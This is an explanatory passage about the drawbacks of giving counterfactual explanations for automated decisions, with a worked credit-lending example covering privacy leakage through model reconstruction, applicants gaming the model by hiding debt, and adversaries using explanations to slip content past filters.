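Three organisations raised privacy concerns with Bhatt and colleagues, because outsiders can sometimes use explanations to reconstruct a model or to learn about the people in its training data. In the small credit model, suppose the letter gives the applicant's risk of 42 and her risk after each single change (17, 19 or 38). A rival who knows which terms the formula contains needs only one more score, such as the 5 for someone with no problems, to work out every number in it. Real models are far larger and would take more scores to reconstruct, but a large lender sends many thousands of letters.

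The lender can reveal less by giving decisions instead of scores and by limiting how many hypothetical files anyone may test. These limits would also hinder an outside auditor, who should get fuller access but be required to keep what they learn confidential.

The other drawback is gaming, where people change the information in their file without changing the facts. Carrillo and colleagues note that candidates for benefits have a strong incentive to under-report their income, which is one reason agencies estimate it from other facts. Once families learn that a car counts against them, some may leave it off the form.

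Paying off debt may make an applicant a safer borrower, but hiding it does not. Suppose the hypothetical lender has 10,000 applicants and refuses 1,500, of whom 150 reapply with their debt concealed. The model now predicts an average default risk of 16.6% for these 150, so the lender accepts them all and expects about 25 defaults. Their true average risk is still 39.6%, so about 59 will default.

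The danger is greater when the decision subject is an adversary. Bhatt and colleagues point out that searching for a counterfactual has the same mathematical form as searching for a small change that fools a model. Someone who uploads violent images could use a counterfactual to get them past a filter, so a platform has good reason to give only general explanations.

A lender has less excuse for withholding its reasons, because it can check most debts with a credit bureau. If it withheld them, it would still accept applicants who guessed that debt mattered and hid it, and applicants refused because of someone else's missed payment could not find out why.
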